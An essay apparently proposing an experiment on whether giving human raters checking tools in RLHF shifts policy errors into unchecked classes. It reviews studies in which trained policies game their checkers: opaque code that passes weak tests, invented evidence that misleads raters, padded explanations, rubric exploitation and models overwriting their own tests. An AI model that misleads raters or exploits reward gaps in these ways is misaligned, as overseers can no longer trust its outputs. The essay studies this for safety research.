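Growing confidence would be useful evidence. A policy that has merely gotten worse at dates should make more mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for each mistake to be more convincing. The comparison should use the number of uncaught errors per 100 answers, because the share of errors that raters miss can rise without any new errors, as in the robotics example.

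### Approval or neglect

A skill can decline because training does nothing to maintain it. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement training could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable math problems by more than 80%, with the model confidently answering them instead. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, found that models begin to fail problems they had previously solved, even as their average accuracy rises. Both results could occur even if no rater believed anything false.

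Forgetting that happens equally in every arm cancels out of the cross effect, so the rival explanation works only if code execution makes date accuracy fall more. This is plausible, because raters who can run the programs would base more of their choices on the code and fewer on the dates. Accurate dates would then earn less reward than in the no-tool arm, and training would optimize more for code.

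One way to separate the explanations is to look at which false statements become more common. Shkolnikov uses the example of a model that can trade on inside information and must then report whether it did. Falsely denying a trade protects the gains, while falsely confessing to one gains nothing. An unreliable model should make both kinds of false report, while one that favors only the profitable kind is responding to the advantage.

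The audit could similarly separate errors that make an answer look better, such as a confident wrong date or an invented test, from errors that don't, such as saying that a well-documented event has no known date. If approval is the cause, mainly the first kind should rise, whereas neglect should raise both. Olken used similar reasoning to check that the audits had reduced theft rather than attracted better builders. Better builders should also have improved cheap features of the road, such as how firmly it was packed, but those did not change.

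Another test compares copies of one model trained with different rewards. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned only from examples of false theorems. Its score on general math problems rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its recognition of true theorems fell to zero. Further training of two copies of this model, on the same data but with different reward schemes, then produced scores 33 points apart. General forgetting can't explain that difference, because both copies started with the same knowledge.

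The switch design would allow the same kind of comparison. If false dates become rarer once raters lose code execution, forgetting is unlikely to be the cause, but neglect through shifted effort remains possible because raters' choices would again depend more on dates.

It would also be informative if code errors returned when raters lost access to code execution. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on flawed tests until it often passed them with wrong programs. Training on a full set of tests cut this cheating from 40% of answers to 3%. When the flawed tests came back, cheating reached 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the full tests had suppressed the behavior without erasing what the model had learned.

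If code errors returned as quickly in the experiment on raters, the tool would probably have taught the policy when broken code fails to earn reward, as well as how to write better code. But a KL penalty also pulls a policy back toward its starting behavior, so the researchers would need to compare how quickly the errors returned with how quickly they developed in the no-tool arm.

### Whether the policy had a better answer

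If a policy gives the wrong year for Britain's calendar change, it isn't hiding the right one if it never learned it. The simplest check is to ask the same question in a form where the answer is easy to verify, such as "In which year did Britain adopt the Gregorian calendar?" If the policy answers 1752 to that question but writes 1782 in the longer answer with the code, the error isn't due to never having learned the date.

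Several replies are needed because the policy chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the plain question gets 1752 in 90 of 100 tries. If 1782 appears in 10 of 100 long answers, chance explains the difference. If it appears in 60, something about the longer request has shifted the answer. Shkolnikov also warns that a later question gives the model new text, so its reply doesn't prove that the earlier answer contradicted something the model had already settled on. The plain questions should therefore be asked in fresh conversations, and in every arm.

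Suppose 5 of the 6 extra factual errors concern dates that the policy gives correctly when asked directly. Forgetting could then explain at most one of the six. *Telling FIBS* takes a similar shortcut by assuming that any model believes a well-known fact. But the five errors still wouldn't prove deception. The labeling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary factual errors and treat a contradiction alone as insufficient evidence.

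If the policy is wrong in both forms, it may still be misleading raters about how sure it is. Asking it for a range of years it is confident about tests this. A policy that replies "1740 to 1760" could have given a more honest answer than a bare "1782".

The policy also needs a fair chance of being right, because a policy that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound right. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the story questions. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model saw none of the story. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They did not repeat the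 human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would still have been misled.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it recognizes a wrong answer. Beigi and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. The model acknowledged that the output was wrong in 11% of its reasoning about these programs early in training and in 74% by step 200. Reasoning that doesn't mention the problem is weaker evidence that the model missed it, because when asked directly, the model could recognize many exploits it hadn't mentioned in its reasoning.

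Evidence from inside the network would also need a control. *Rift* (2026) compares a model that hides a truth it knows with a "naive liar" trained to give the same wrong answers without learning the right ones. Since both models give wrong answers, being wrong can't explain any internal difference between them.

### Whether the policy responds to what the rater believes

A policy that knows the right date might still write the wrong one out of habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens the door, whereas a bluffing poker player acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards. One could test which description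 fits the dog by watching what it does when the owner is plainly skeptical.

They apply this to a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may have learned a reflex to write harshly about some groups. The summaries would look the same in both cases.

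The false dates pose the same problem. In the rater experiment, the nearest equivalent of the skeptical owner is the flipped sentence about what the rater can check. If flipping that sentence doesn't change how often the policy writes false dates, the policy resembles the dog that keeps whining, and it would be more accurate to say that training rewarded a habit that happens to mislead.

These tests could show at most that training taught the policy to mislead, not that the policy invented the strategy. Shkolnikov treats invention as a separate claim, since a model can reproduce deceptive patterns that its training or prompt supplied. If the policy did adjust to its rater in this experiment, the raters' approval would have supplied the pattern.

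## What training experiments have found so far

No published study appears to have randomized human raters' tools and then trained a policy on each group's ratings, but several have done part of this. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different fact-checking aids but didn't train a policy on the ratings. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning at work trained policies for a simulated robot called Hopper. Each rated its movements for 21 minutes with a standard interface that shows two at a time and for 21 minutes with a new interactive one, in varying order. The new interface led to the better policy for seven of the ten people. If the two interfaces were equally good, the new one would win for at least seven people about 17% of the time. Like the proposed experiment, this study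 changed how people rated and then compared the trained policies, but it measured a single movement score rather than classes of error.

*RLHS* (2025) collects feedback after simulating an answer's consequences, instead of on the answer alone. In a study with people recruited online, a policy trained this way brought them more real benefit than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and they rated it higher in hindsight. Better-informed feedback can therefore improve the trained policy. But simulating consequences doesn't let raters check a claim, and the study measured overall benefit and satisfaction.

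Most of the other evidence comes from automated rewards. Researchers train a policy against a check that they know to be incomplete, then measure the results with a more complete one. The errors that the incomplete check misses can become more common, or just fall less than they would have under a better check. For example, if a policy starts with 30 false dates per 100 answers and ends with 40, unchecked errors have grown. If it ends with 28 when a complete check would have brought them down to 10, training has only failed to remove them. Migration means growth compared with the no-tool arm. Hardly any of these experiments has an equivalent of that arm, so researchers usually compare the results with the start of training or with a run under the complete check.

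### Rewarding programs that pass two simple tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured people's judgments before and after training. The reward in its programming experiment was meant to imitate a human rater with a Run button. Raters in a pilot wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and none otherwise. The problems came from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Answer A's leap-year function would earn full reward if the two tests used 2023 and 2024.

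The two-test reward was a fair approximation of a rater who does little testing. Its correlation with the raters' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' judgments.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from the starting policy and the trained policy. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On problems that both policies got wrong, raters approved 29.6% of the starting policy's programs and 47.9% of the trained policy's. Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on the trained policy's programs (p = 0.049), although they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

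These figures give a rough count of uncaught errors. The starting policy was right about 35% of the time, and training did not make wrong programs more common. If 65 of every 100 programs were wrong both before and after training, raters would have approved about 19 of the wrong ones before and 31 after.

The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the starting policy's, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. These programs often passed every test the rater wrote, whereas the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On one problem, the starting policy's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and raters could see which condition it had missed. The trained policy's program passed only 32.6%, but raters struggled to follow it and accepted it after it passed all three tests they wrote.

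This resembles migration inside a single error class, because code errors that a quick test exposes were replaced by code errors that it misses. This result provides no evidence about dates or citations, and training did not use the raters' own judgments.

The researchers also trained a policy that earned reward only for programs that passed all the tests. Its correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. Raters judging its programs became more confident and better calibrated. This is good evidence that the two-test policy misled raters in large part because its reward checked less.

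In their re-examination for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and capped answers at 384 tokens (word fragments). A cap that tight could itself push a policy toward dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't retrain on the programming task to test this. If the same limits applied to the policy trained on all the tests, the limits can't be why it misled raters less.

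### A judge that never saw the story

The other half of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used questions about long stories. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another on 38,716 general comparisons collected by the website Chatbot Arena. Neither was given the story when it scored an argument.

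The 35 human evaluators could read the story, but they had only three minutes. After the policy was trained with the first reward model, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With the general reward model, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. Access to the source did not protect these evaluators, so raters in the citation-lookup arm may also be easy to mislead if they have little time to read.

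The re-examination found that the policy had barely seen the stories either, because the code cut them from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions to estimate how many examples this had made unanswerable. When they reproduced the original training, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, but the policy was guessing and then arguing for its guess. It gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

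Accuracy rose to 72% in the repaired version, which changed three things at once. It gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, had the policy reason before answering, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.

To see how much the story mattered, the re-examination kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so by the re-examination's definition the policy had stopped hacking the reward. That distinction means little when accuracy starts near chance, because it has almost no room to fall. Without new human ratings, nobody knows whether the policy's arguments had become more convincing. The re-examination also did not retrain with the other reward model, which was fitted to judgments of arguments.

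The two Llama 3.1 runs differ in whether the judge could check the argument against the story, but also in whether the policy had the story, so they don't isolate the effect of giving the judge a tool. Without the story, the policy couldn't have answered well under any judge, so the 72% shows what happens when both the policy and the judge have the story. The judge's new instructions also described an automatic check that marked whether each quote matched the story. If those marks remained when the story was removed, the judge still had a crude form of citation lookup.

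Chandna, Fluri and Carroll consider it a major bug that the judge did not see the story. The original first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't had the whole story either. The three replied that those judges had other information to go on. In the proposed experiment on raters, a reward model without the source is normal, even in the citation-lookup arm, so a judge that reads the story each time it scores an answer has more information than any reward model there. The truncated stories, which left the policy to guess, are the more damaging flaw.

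Some evidence that preference training makes wrong answers more convincing doesn't depend on this code. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two families of open models through successive stages of training and measured how well AI raters could tell right answers from wrong ones by their explanations. On school math problems, one model's score on wrong answers fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training directly on preference comparisons. The overall measure changed little, and the AI raters may miss different things than people do.

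### A checker that ignores irrelevant reasons

Arunkumar and colleagues, whose model learned to pad its explanations of access-control decisions, also trained it against checkers with other kinds of gaps. Each access request had ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contained passwords. There were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to try them all and list exactly which features had settled the decision.

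An explanation's true score combines precision, the share of the cited features that mattered, and recall, the share of a complete set of reasons that the explanation cites. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that mattered, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.375, so it scores 0.55 before penalties.

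The researchers then built seven faulty checkers and trained the same starting model against each for 150 steps. They also ran the exact scorer during training but never used it as the reward. The starting model scored 0.731 on test rules it had not trained on. The table gives the results, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

| Checker used for training | What it missed | Final true score | Features cited, start to end |
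|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Are the reasons sufficient? | Irrelevant reasons | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | Irrelevant reasons | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Final decision only | All reasons | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Varies | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Lacks one security rule | Effects of that rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
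| Lumps similar features together | Differences within a group | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| AI judge | Occasional misreadings | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The sufficiency checker tested whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. Extra features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the checker did not penalize padding. Training with the recall-only checker also led to padding, and that checker reported 0.974 at the end of training, when the true score was 0.692. In these runs, an unchecked error grew relative to both the start of training and the exact scorer.

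The checker that lacked a rule and the one that grouped features did little harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly, even though they often misjudged how good each one was.

The run rewarded only for the final decision is the closest one here to a no-tool arm, because its reward did not depend on the reasons. Its explanations became shorter lists, while the sufficiency checker's became longer ones. A partial check on the reasons therefore produced more padding than no check, which is a positive cross effect. The total scores also suggest this effect (0.667 and 0.639 against 0.714), but they are weaker evidence. In a later repetition on different software, the sufficiency run lost more relative to the exact scorer than the decision-only run did with one random seed (0.083 against 0.019) and about the same with another (0.093 against 0.094).

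The split between the two kinds of error also appeared on five real access policies that the models had never seen. The padded model's recall was 0.965, against 0.880 for the starting model. Its precision was unchanged at about 0.70, so irrelevant reasons were no more common per cited feature, but there were more of them per explanation because the model cited nearly everything. The combined score did not reflect this increase. At 0.779, it was the highest of the six models tested, although the differences in that score were within chance.

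Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict the damage in advance. They showed each checker pairs of explanations and measured its *selection error*, s, the probability that it scores the worse one higher. This was about 0.21 for the sufficiency checker. They combined it with u, the share of training steps in which the checker gave the model's answers differing scores, since identical scores teach nothing:

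damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is the true score lost compared with the exact scorer. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them, so overrating did more than twice the damage. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the measured loss was 0.204.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the constants to the same runs. When they rebuilt the experiment on other software, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the sufficiency checker, but the measured loss was 0.084. Across ten repetitions with two models, the loss was always positive but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested possible causes, including differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable parameters, but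 none explained the gap.

The direction of the effects held up much better. In every repetition, training with the sufficiency checker ended with more cited features than training with the exact scorer. Relative to their selection error, checkers that overrated again did more harm than checkers that underrated. The loss also depended on the model's ability. It was only 0.017 for Phi-3.5-mini, indistinguishable from zero, but 0.087 after more preliminary training on good examples. For the experiment on raters, this suggests that a pilot could predict which errors will increase but not by how much, and that a weak policy might show no migration where a stronger one would.

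### When a gap stops progress and when it does damage

The sufficiency checker caused harm through one kind of padding. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of gap more systematically in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could compute the right answer to every problem, and the researchers deliberately added mistakes to the reward. Some mistakes were random, while others followed a rule, such as accepting any answer within 10% of the right one or any answer that contained a certain word.

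| Wrong answers accepted in training | Qwen, correct answers | OLMo, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random checking mistakes do little harm, because a policy can't learn to cause them. Accepting answers within 10%, which is like a rater letting 1750 pass for 1752, left both models much better than they started but well short of models trained with exact checking. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting nearly every remaining wrong answer, so it gave the models almost no signal for correcting them. Total errors still fell, so this was a failure to improve further, as it was with "Certainly".

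Errors increased only with "python". The models mostly put "Certainly" in front of their ordinary working, but with "python" they wrote what looked like a program and made up its output. Training reinforced this bad method along with the word.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A\*(y) is how far an answer's true reward lies above or below the average for its question, in standard deviations. If a policy answers a question four times and gets two right, each right answer has an A\* of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is their average A\*, (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

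One experiment trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, accepting any wrong answer that contained the phrase. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the starting model's answers and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. The model trained with it finished at 68% correct. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Its model finished at 2% correct, repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but was rarer, at 5.9%. Its model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% correct.

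Confident dates probably behave like "to the result". If a policy tends to sound sure when it knows the year, confident dates are more often correct, and approving them without checking should stop accuracy from improving rather than greatly reduce it. Date accuracy would also stop improving in the no-tool arm, since those raters can't look anything up either. The cross effect would then be zero, and the result would be removal. Migration would require that checking the code cause the policy to write false dates it wouldn't otherwise have written.

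Two of their other results affect how to read the pilot's detection rates. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to guess consistently high or low. So a tool that catches more errors can still make training worse if the errors it misses are all in the same direction. It also matters how consistently the checker rewards an error. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model ignored the word. This fits the earlier calculation on bluffing, in which honesty can earn more reward even when raters miss some bluffs.

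Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds and found the same patterns, which also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. But a sum has one right answer, so none of these runs could show an error moving from one class to another.

### Better on the checklist, worse elsewhere

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to covering several classes of error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own checklist of what a good answer should contain. An AI checker marked each item as met or not, and the reward was the share of items met, weighted by importance. For each subject, one run used a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with everything else identical. A panel of three stronger models from different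 companies marked the same answers for comparison.

At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the checker's newly credited items the whole panel rejected. With the weak checker, the rejected share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

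The false share of new credits can grow without the answers getting worse, because new credits also include real improvements, and as those run out, false credits make up more of the total. The panel's own score for the weak-checker policies rose a little and then leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak checker lost a quarter of its gain late in training, while the one trained with the strong checker kept improving. So the weak checker's effect was mostly a failure to improve, followed by some real decline.

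The researchers also sorted about 53,000 false credits by whether the checker had accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred something the answer never stated, or settled for the right general topic. The mix barely changed during training, and it was nearly the same for both checkers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. This is little evidence against errors migrating, because the two checkers had the same weak spots to different degrees, so the mix had no particular reason to shift. A code-execution arm and a search arm would have different weak spots.

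The most relevant result is that, even with the strong checker, judges using the checklist preferred the trained policy, while judges asked simply which answer was better preferred the untrained model. The trained policy had improved mostly in completeness and had become worse in factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness. Within the same answers, qualities the checklist rewarded improved while qualities it left out declined, as migration predicts.

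The lost accuracy can't yet be called migration, because the study compared the trained policy with the untrained model, not with a policy trained without the checklist. The trained policy also wrote longer answers with more claims, which could account for some of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence linking the loss to the checklists correlational. AI judges made all the measurements.

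Their study also offers a possible warning sign. Moya and colleagues proved that a checker's verdicts can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong, so any alarm needs outside information. Mahmoud and colleagues used the text of the checklist. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak checkers' own scores kept climbing to the end or nearly so. But this signal can show only that the policy has stopped learning what is on the checklist, so it would not warn of falling accuracy if the checklist didn't include accuracy.

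### The wider set of studies

*Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis published by October 2026, covers 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, 46 of which train a policy. Its main conclusion is that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes it. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse. When mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can't turn into reward, accuracy slips gradually or the damage stays limited.

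The collapses are clear cases in which the errors that a check accepts grew during training. In Zhao's work, an AI judge tended to approve any answer that opened with a stock phrase of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Zhang found no such growth with programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems changed by 0.20. The amount of wrong code that the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, so the faulty tests inflated the score but had almost no other effect.

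Whether a policy exploits a gap depends partly on whether it finds it. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which researchers gave AI judges deliberate biases. Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to find those less related to the task. In an experiment by Khalifa, models could overwrite the program that tested them, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. By contrast, a policy that doesn't know what year Britain switched calendars will produce false dates from the first training step, without having to discover anything.

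The synthesis gives a rough guide to how accurate a check must be. Policies trained with AI judges that were right at most 81% of the time ended up worse than they started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved them. Human raters would often be right less than 81% of the time on hard material, as unaided raters were on the difficult sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues. But the cases differ because those policies were optimized directly against the judge, while raters' mistakes reach a policy only through a reward model fitted to thousands of their choices.

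*Checking the Checkers* mostly leaves out such reward models, and the studies it does cover are similar in ways that limit what we can learn from them about raters. Of the 46 that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train anything larger than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and in a mathematical task with one checkable answer, errors cannot move to another class.

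## What else could produce the same pattern

If errors appear to migrate, random assignment rules out differences between raters in the two arms as the cause, but it doesn't show how the tool had this effect. A tool changes how raters spend their time and what they look for. The ratings then pass through a reward model, a training run and an audit, any of which can create a difference between the arms or erase one.

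### Time, fatigue and priorities

If a comparison takes three minutes by reading and five with a code runner, a hundred hours of work yields 2,000 ratings in the no-tool arm and 1,200 in the code-execution arm. Fewer ratings make a reward model less reliable on everything, including dates. If ratings normally make dates more accurate, having fewer of them could by itself leave more false dates in the code-execution arm, which would look like migration. If ratings normally favor bluffs, having fewer of them would weaken that effect and hide migration.

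Having every group judge the same pairs removes this problem, but the raters with code execution then need 167 hours instead of 100 and may tire. The researchers can spread the work over more days and give everyone the same daily hours. *SCOOTER* (2025) had online raters judge real and altered images and found that ratings were mostly consistent across times of day. One of its experiments showed larger deviations, and the paper suggests setting fixed working hours for participants.

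Individual raters also differ greatly in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median times on 60 pairs of stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout. They also recalculated the results with each annotator left out in turn and found that this person had not skewed them. Researchers running the randomized-tools experiment could do the same by refitting each arm's reward model without each rater in turn, which takes far less compute than training another policy.

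If tired raters only made random mistakes, averaging many ratings would cancel them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a shift shared by many raters would remain. In their example, distress from sustained strain might lead raters to prefer answers that comfort the user. If a fraction f of ratings come from distressed raters, and distress raises the chance that they choose a certain kind of answer by δ, the average moves by f × δ, however many ratings there are.

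If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, an even preference between two answers becomes a 53 to 47 split, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fits a score gap of about 0.12. With a KL penalty of strength 0.2, that gap would multiply a fully trained policy's odds of writing the favored answer by about 1.8. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that distress shifts preference ratings, and their numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to any shift that raters share.

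Hours of testing programs could leave raters in the code-execution arm impatient with history by the afternoon, while raters in the other arms would not be affected. The researchers can look for this by spreading planted errors evenly over each work shift and comparing how many false dates raters catch in the first and last hours. They should also assign tools randomly within each workplace. If one office supplied a whole arm, they could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of that office's schedule and other work.

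The earlier explanation of migration through neglect assumed that raters who can run code base more of their choices on the code. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose raters in both arms notice 20% of false dates. When raters without a tool notice one, they reject the answer 90% of the time. Raters with a code runner have seen the program work, and reject it only 45% of the time. False dates then lead to rejection 9% of the time with the code runner and 18% without it, the same difference as if raters with the code runner had noticed half as many.

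Factual errors could also rise if raters notice as many as before but care less about them. A search engine helps raters notice false dates but doesn't make them care more about the ones they notice, so this cause would need a different remedy.

To test whether raters miss a false date or just give it less weight, the researchers can show every arm some pairs in which the date is already marked as false. If raters with a code runner still forgive it more often than other raters, their priorities differ. Scoring code, facts and citations separately and combining the scores with fixed weights would prevent this difference, but the experiment would no longer test the single overall preference that RLHF usually collects.

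### Raters who ignore the tool or bring their own

Some raters with a Run button will never press it, and some without one will paste the program into their own editor. Suppose every arm has the same mix of people, with these invented detection rates:

| Type of rater | Share of raters | Failing programs caught without running them | Failing programs caught by running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code in either arm | 10% | – | 80% |
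| Runs code only if given the button | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Never runs code | 40% | 10% | – |

Raters assigned the tool catch 47% of failing programs, and raters in the no-tool arm catch 22%. Comparing the assigned groups, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis, gives a difference of 25 points. Comparing everyone who runs the code, who catch 73%, with everyone who doesn't, who catch 14%, gives a difference of 59 points. That overstates even the effect of running the code on the middle group, whose detection rises by 50 points, because the people who run code in either arm are better at catching errors and the people who never run it are worse.

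Analysis by assigned group has a drawback too. *Evaluation of biases present in the cohort multiple randomised controlled trial design*, a simulation study of medical trials, points out that it dilutes a treatment's effect when people refuse the treatment. Researchers could instead analyze by actual use and correct for the differences between users and non-users, but *Impact of a school-based water, sanitation, and hygiene intervention on school absence* notes that this works only if they know those differences, and often they don't.

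Another correction uses the random assignment. The tool raised the share of raters who ran code from 10% to 60%, a rise of 0.5, and dividing the 25-point difference by 0.5 recovers the true gain of 50 points. This is an *instrumental variable* estimate, with the random assignment as the instrument. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* lists its assumptions, one of which is that assignment affects the outcome only through use. A rater who never presses the Run button but reads the code less carefully because the button is there would violate that assumption.

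A trial in Madagascar, *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, compared assigned groups in its main analysis and used this kind of correction in a secondary one. The same approach would suit the raters' detection rates, but the correction doesn't work for the trained policies. Each policy learns from its whole group's ratings, and its response isn't proportional to the number of raters who use the tool. In the earlier example, bluffing was no longer worthwhile once raters caught a third of bluffs, so a group that catches 47% affects the policy very differently from one that catches 30%. The researchers should therefore compare policies by assigned group and report how many raters used the tool.

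Both the own effect and the cross effect usually shrink when raters ignore their tool. Outside help can also shrink both, and it is especially damaging when raters in the code-execution arm look up dates on their phones. Those raters can then catch date errors that the experiment needs them to miss, so the policy may show no migration even if raters who could only run code would cause it.

Raters can easily get outside help from chatbots. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models when summarizing text on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They based this on keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text, and they caution that the figure may not apply to tasks that suit chatbots less well.

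Raters produce choices instead of text, so the classifier wouldn't help much here. The researchers could instead plant false facts too obscure for raters to know from memory. If the no-tool arm rejects 40% of these but only 10% of equally obscure true facts, many raters in that arm are probably getting help.

Raters used to searching may also be quicker to quit a job that forbids it. The raters who stay in the no-tool arm would then differ from those in the other arms despite random assignment. Telling recruits before assignment that they might get no tool would reduce this difference, because those who object could leave then. The researchers should still record who leaves each arm and when.

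### What the reward model never receives

When a rater runs a program and it fails, the reward model usually receives the rater's choice but not the error message. Lang and colleagues analyzed raters who see only part of what happened, whereas here the raters see more than the reward model does. How much the missing information matters depends on the type of error. A capable reward model could learn to notice that a leap-year program omits the 400-year rule, because the code is in the answer. It would have to know the correct year to recognize a wrong one, and it usually can't tell from the answer alone whether a cited article supports a claim.

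Suppose raters with citation lookup choose the answer with the genuine source 85% of the time. A reward model that could tell the two answers apart would learn a score gap of about 1.7. If it lacks the evidence to tell them apart, the choices look like noise and the gap is zero. The policy's citations would then improve no more than in the no-tool arm, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the tool didn't help the raters. This can also hide migration, because training doesn't push the policy to replace errors that still earn reward.

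The researchers can check for this before training any policies by giving each arm's reward model pairs of answers that differ in one error and comparing its choices with those of the arm's raters. The test should include errors that models made on their own, because using only planted errors could make the reward models look better than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, drew some of its false answers from models instructed to make subtle mistakes and others from models answering normally. Reward models had the most trouble when all the false answers came from models answering normally.

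One remedy is to give the reward model the tool's output along with the answer. Raters aren't present when the policy trains, so software would have to run every program or fetch every cited page. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has reward models score legal answers together with the retrieved text. Zhao, Hao and colleagues trained a policy with such a model in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026). Their reward model labels each answer from 1 to 7 after checking, among other things, whether the main claim cites a relevant document and whether several independent sources support it.

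After the policy was trained on this reward alone, its average label from a separate AI judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. This suggests that evidence given to a reward model can change the policy trained with it. But the comparison was with the policy before this training, not with a policy trained using a reward model that lacked the documents. The reward model also learned from constructed examples instead of human raters' choices.

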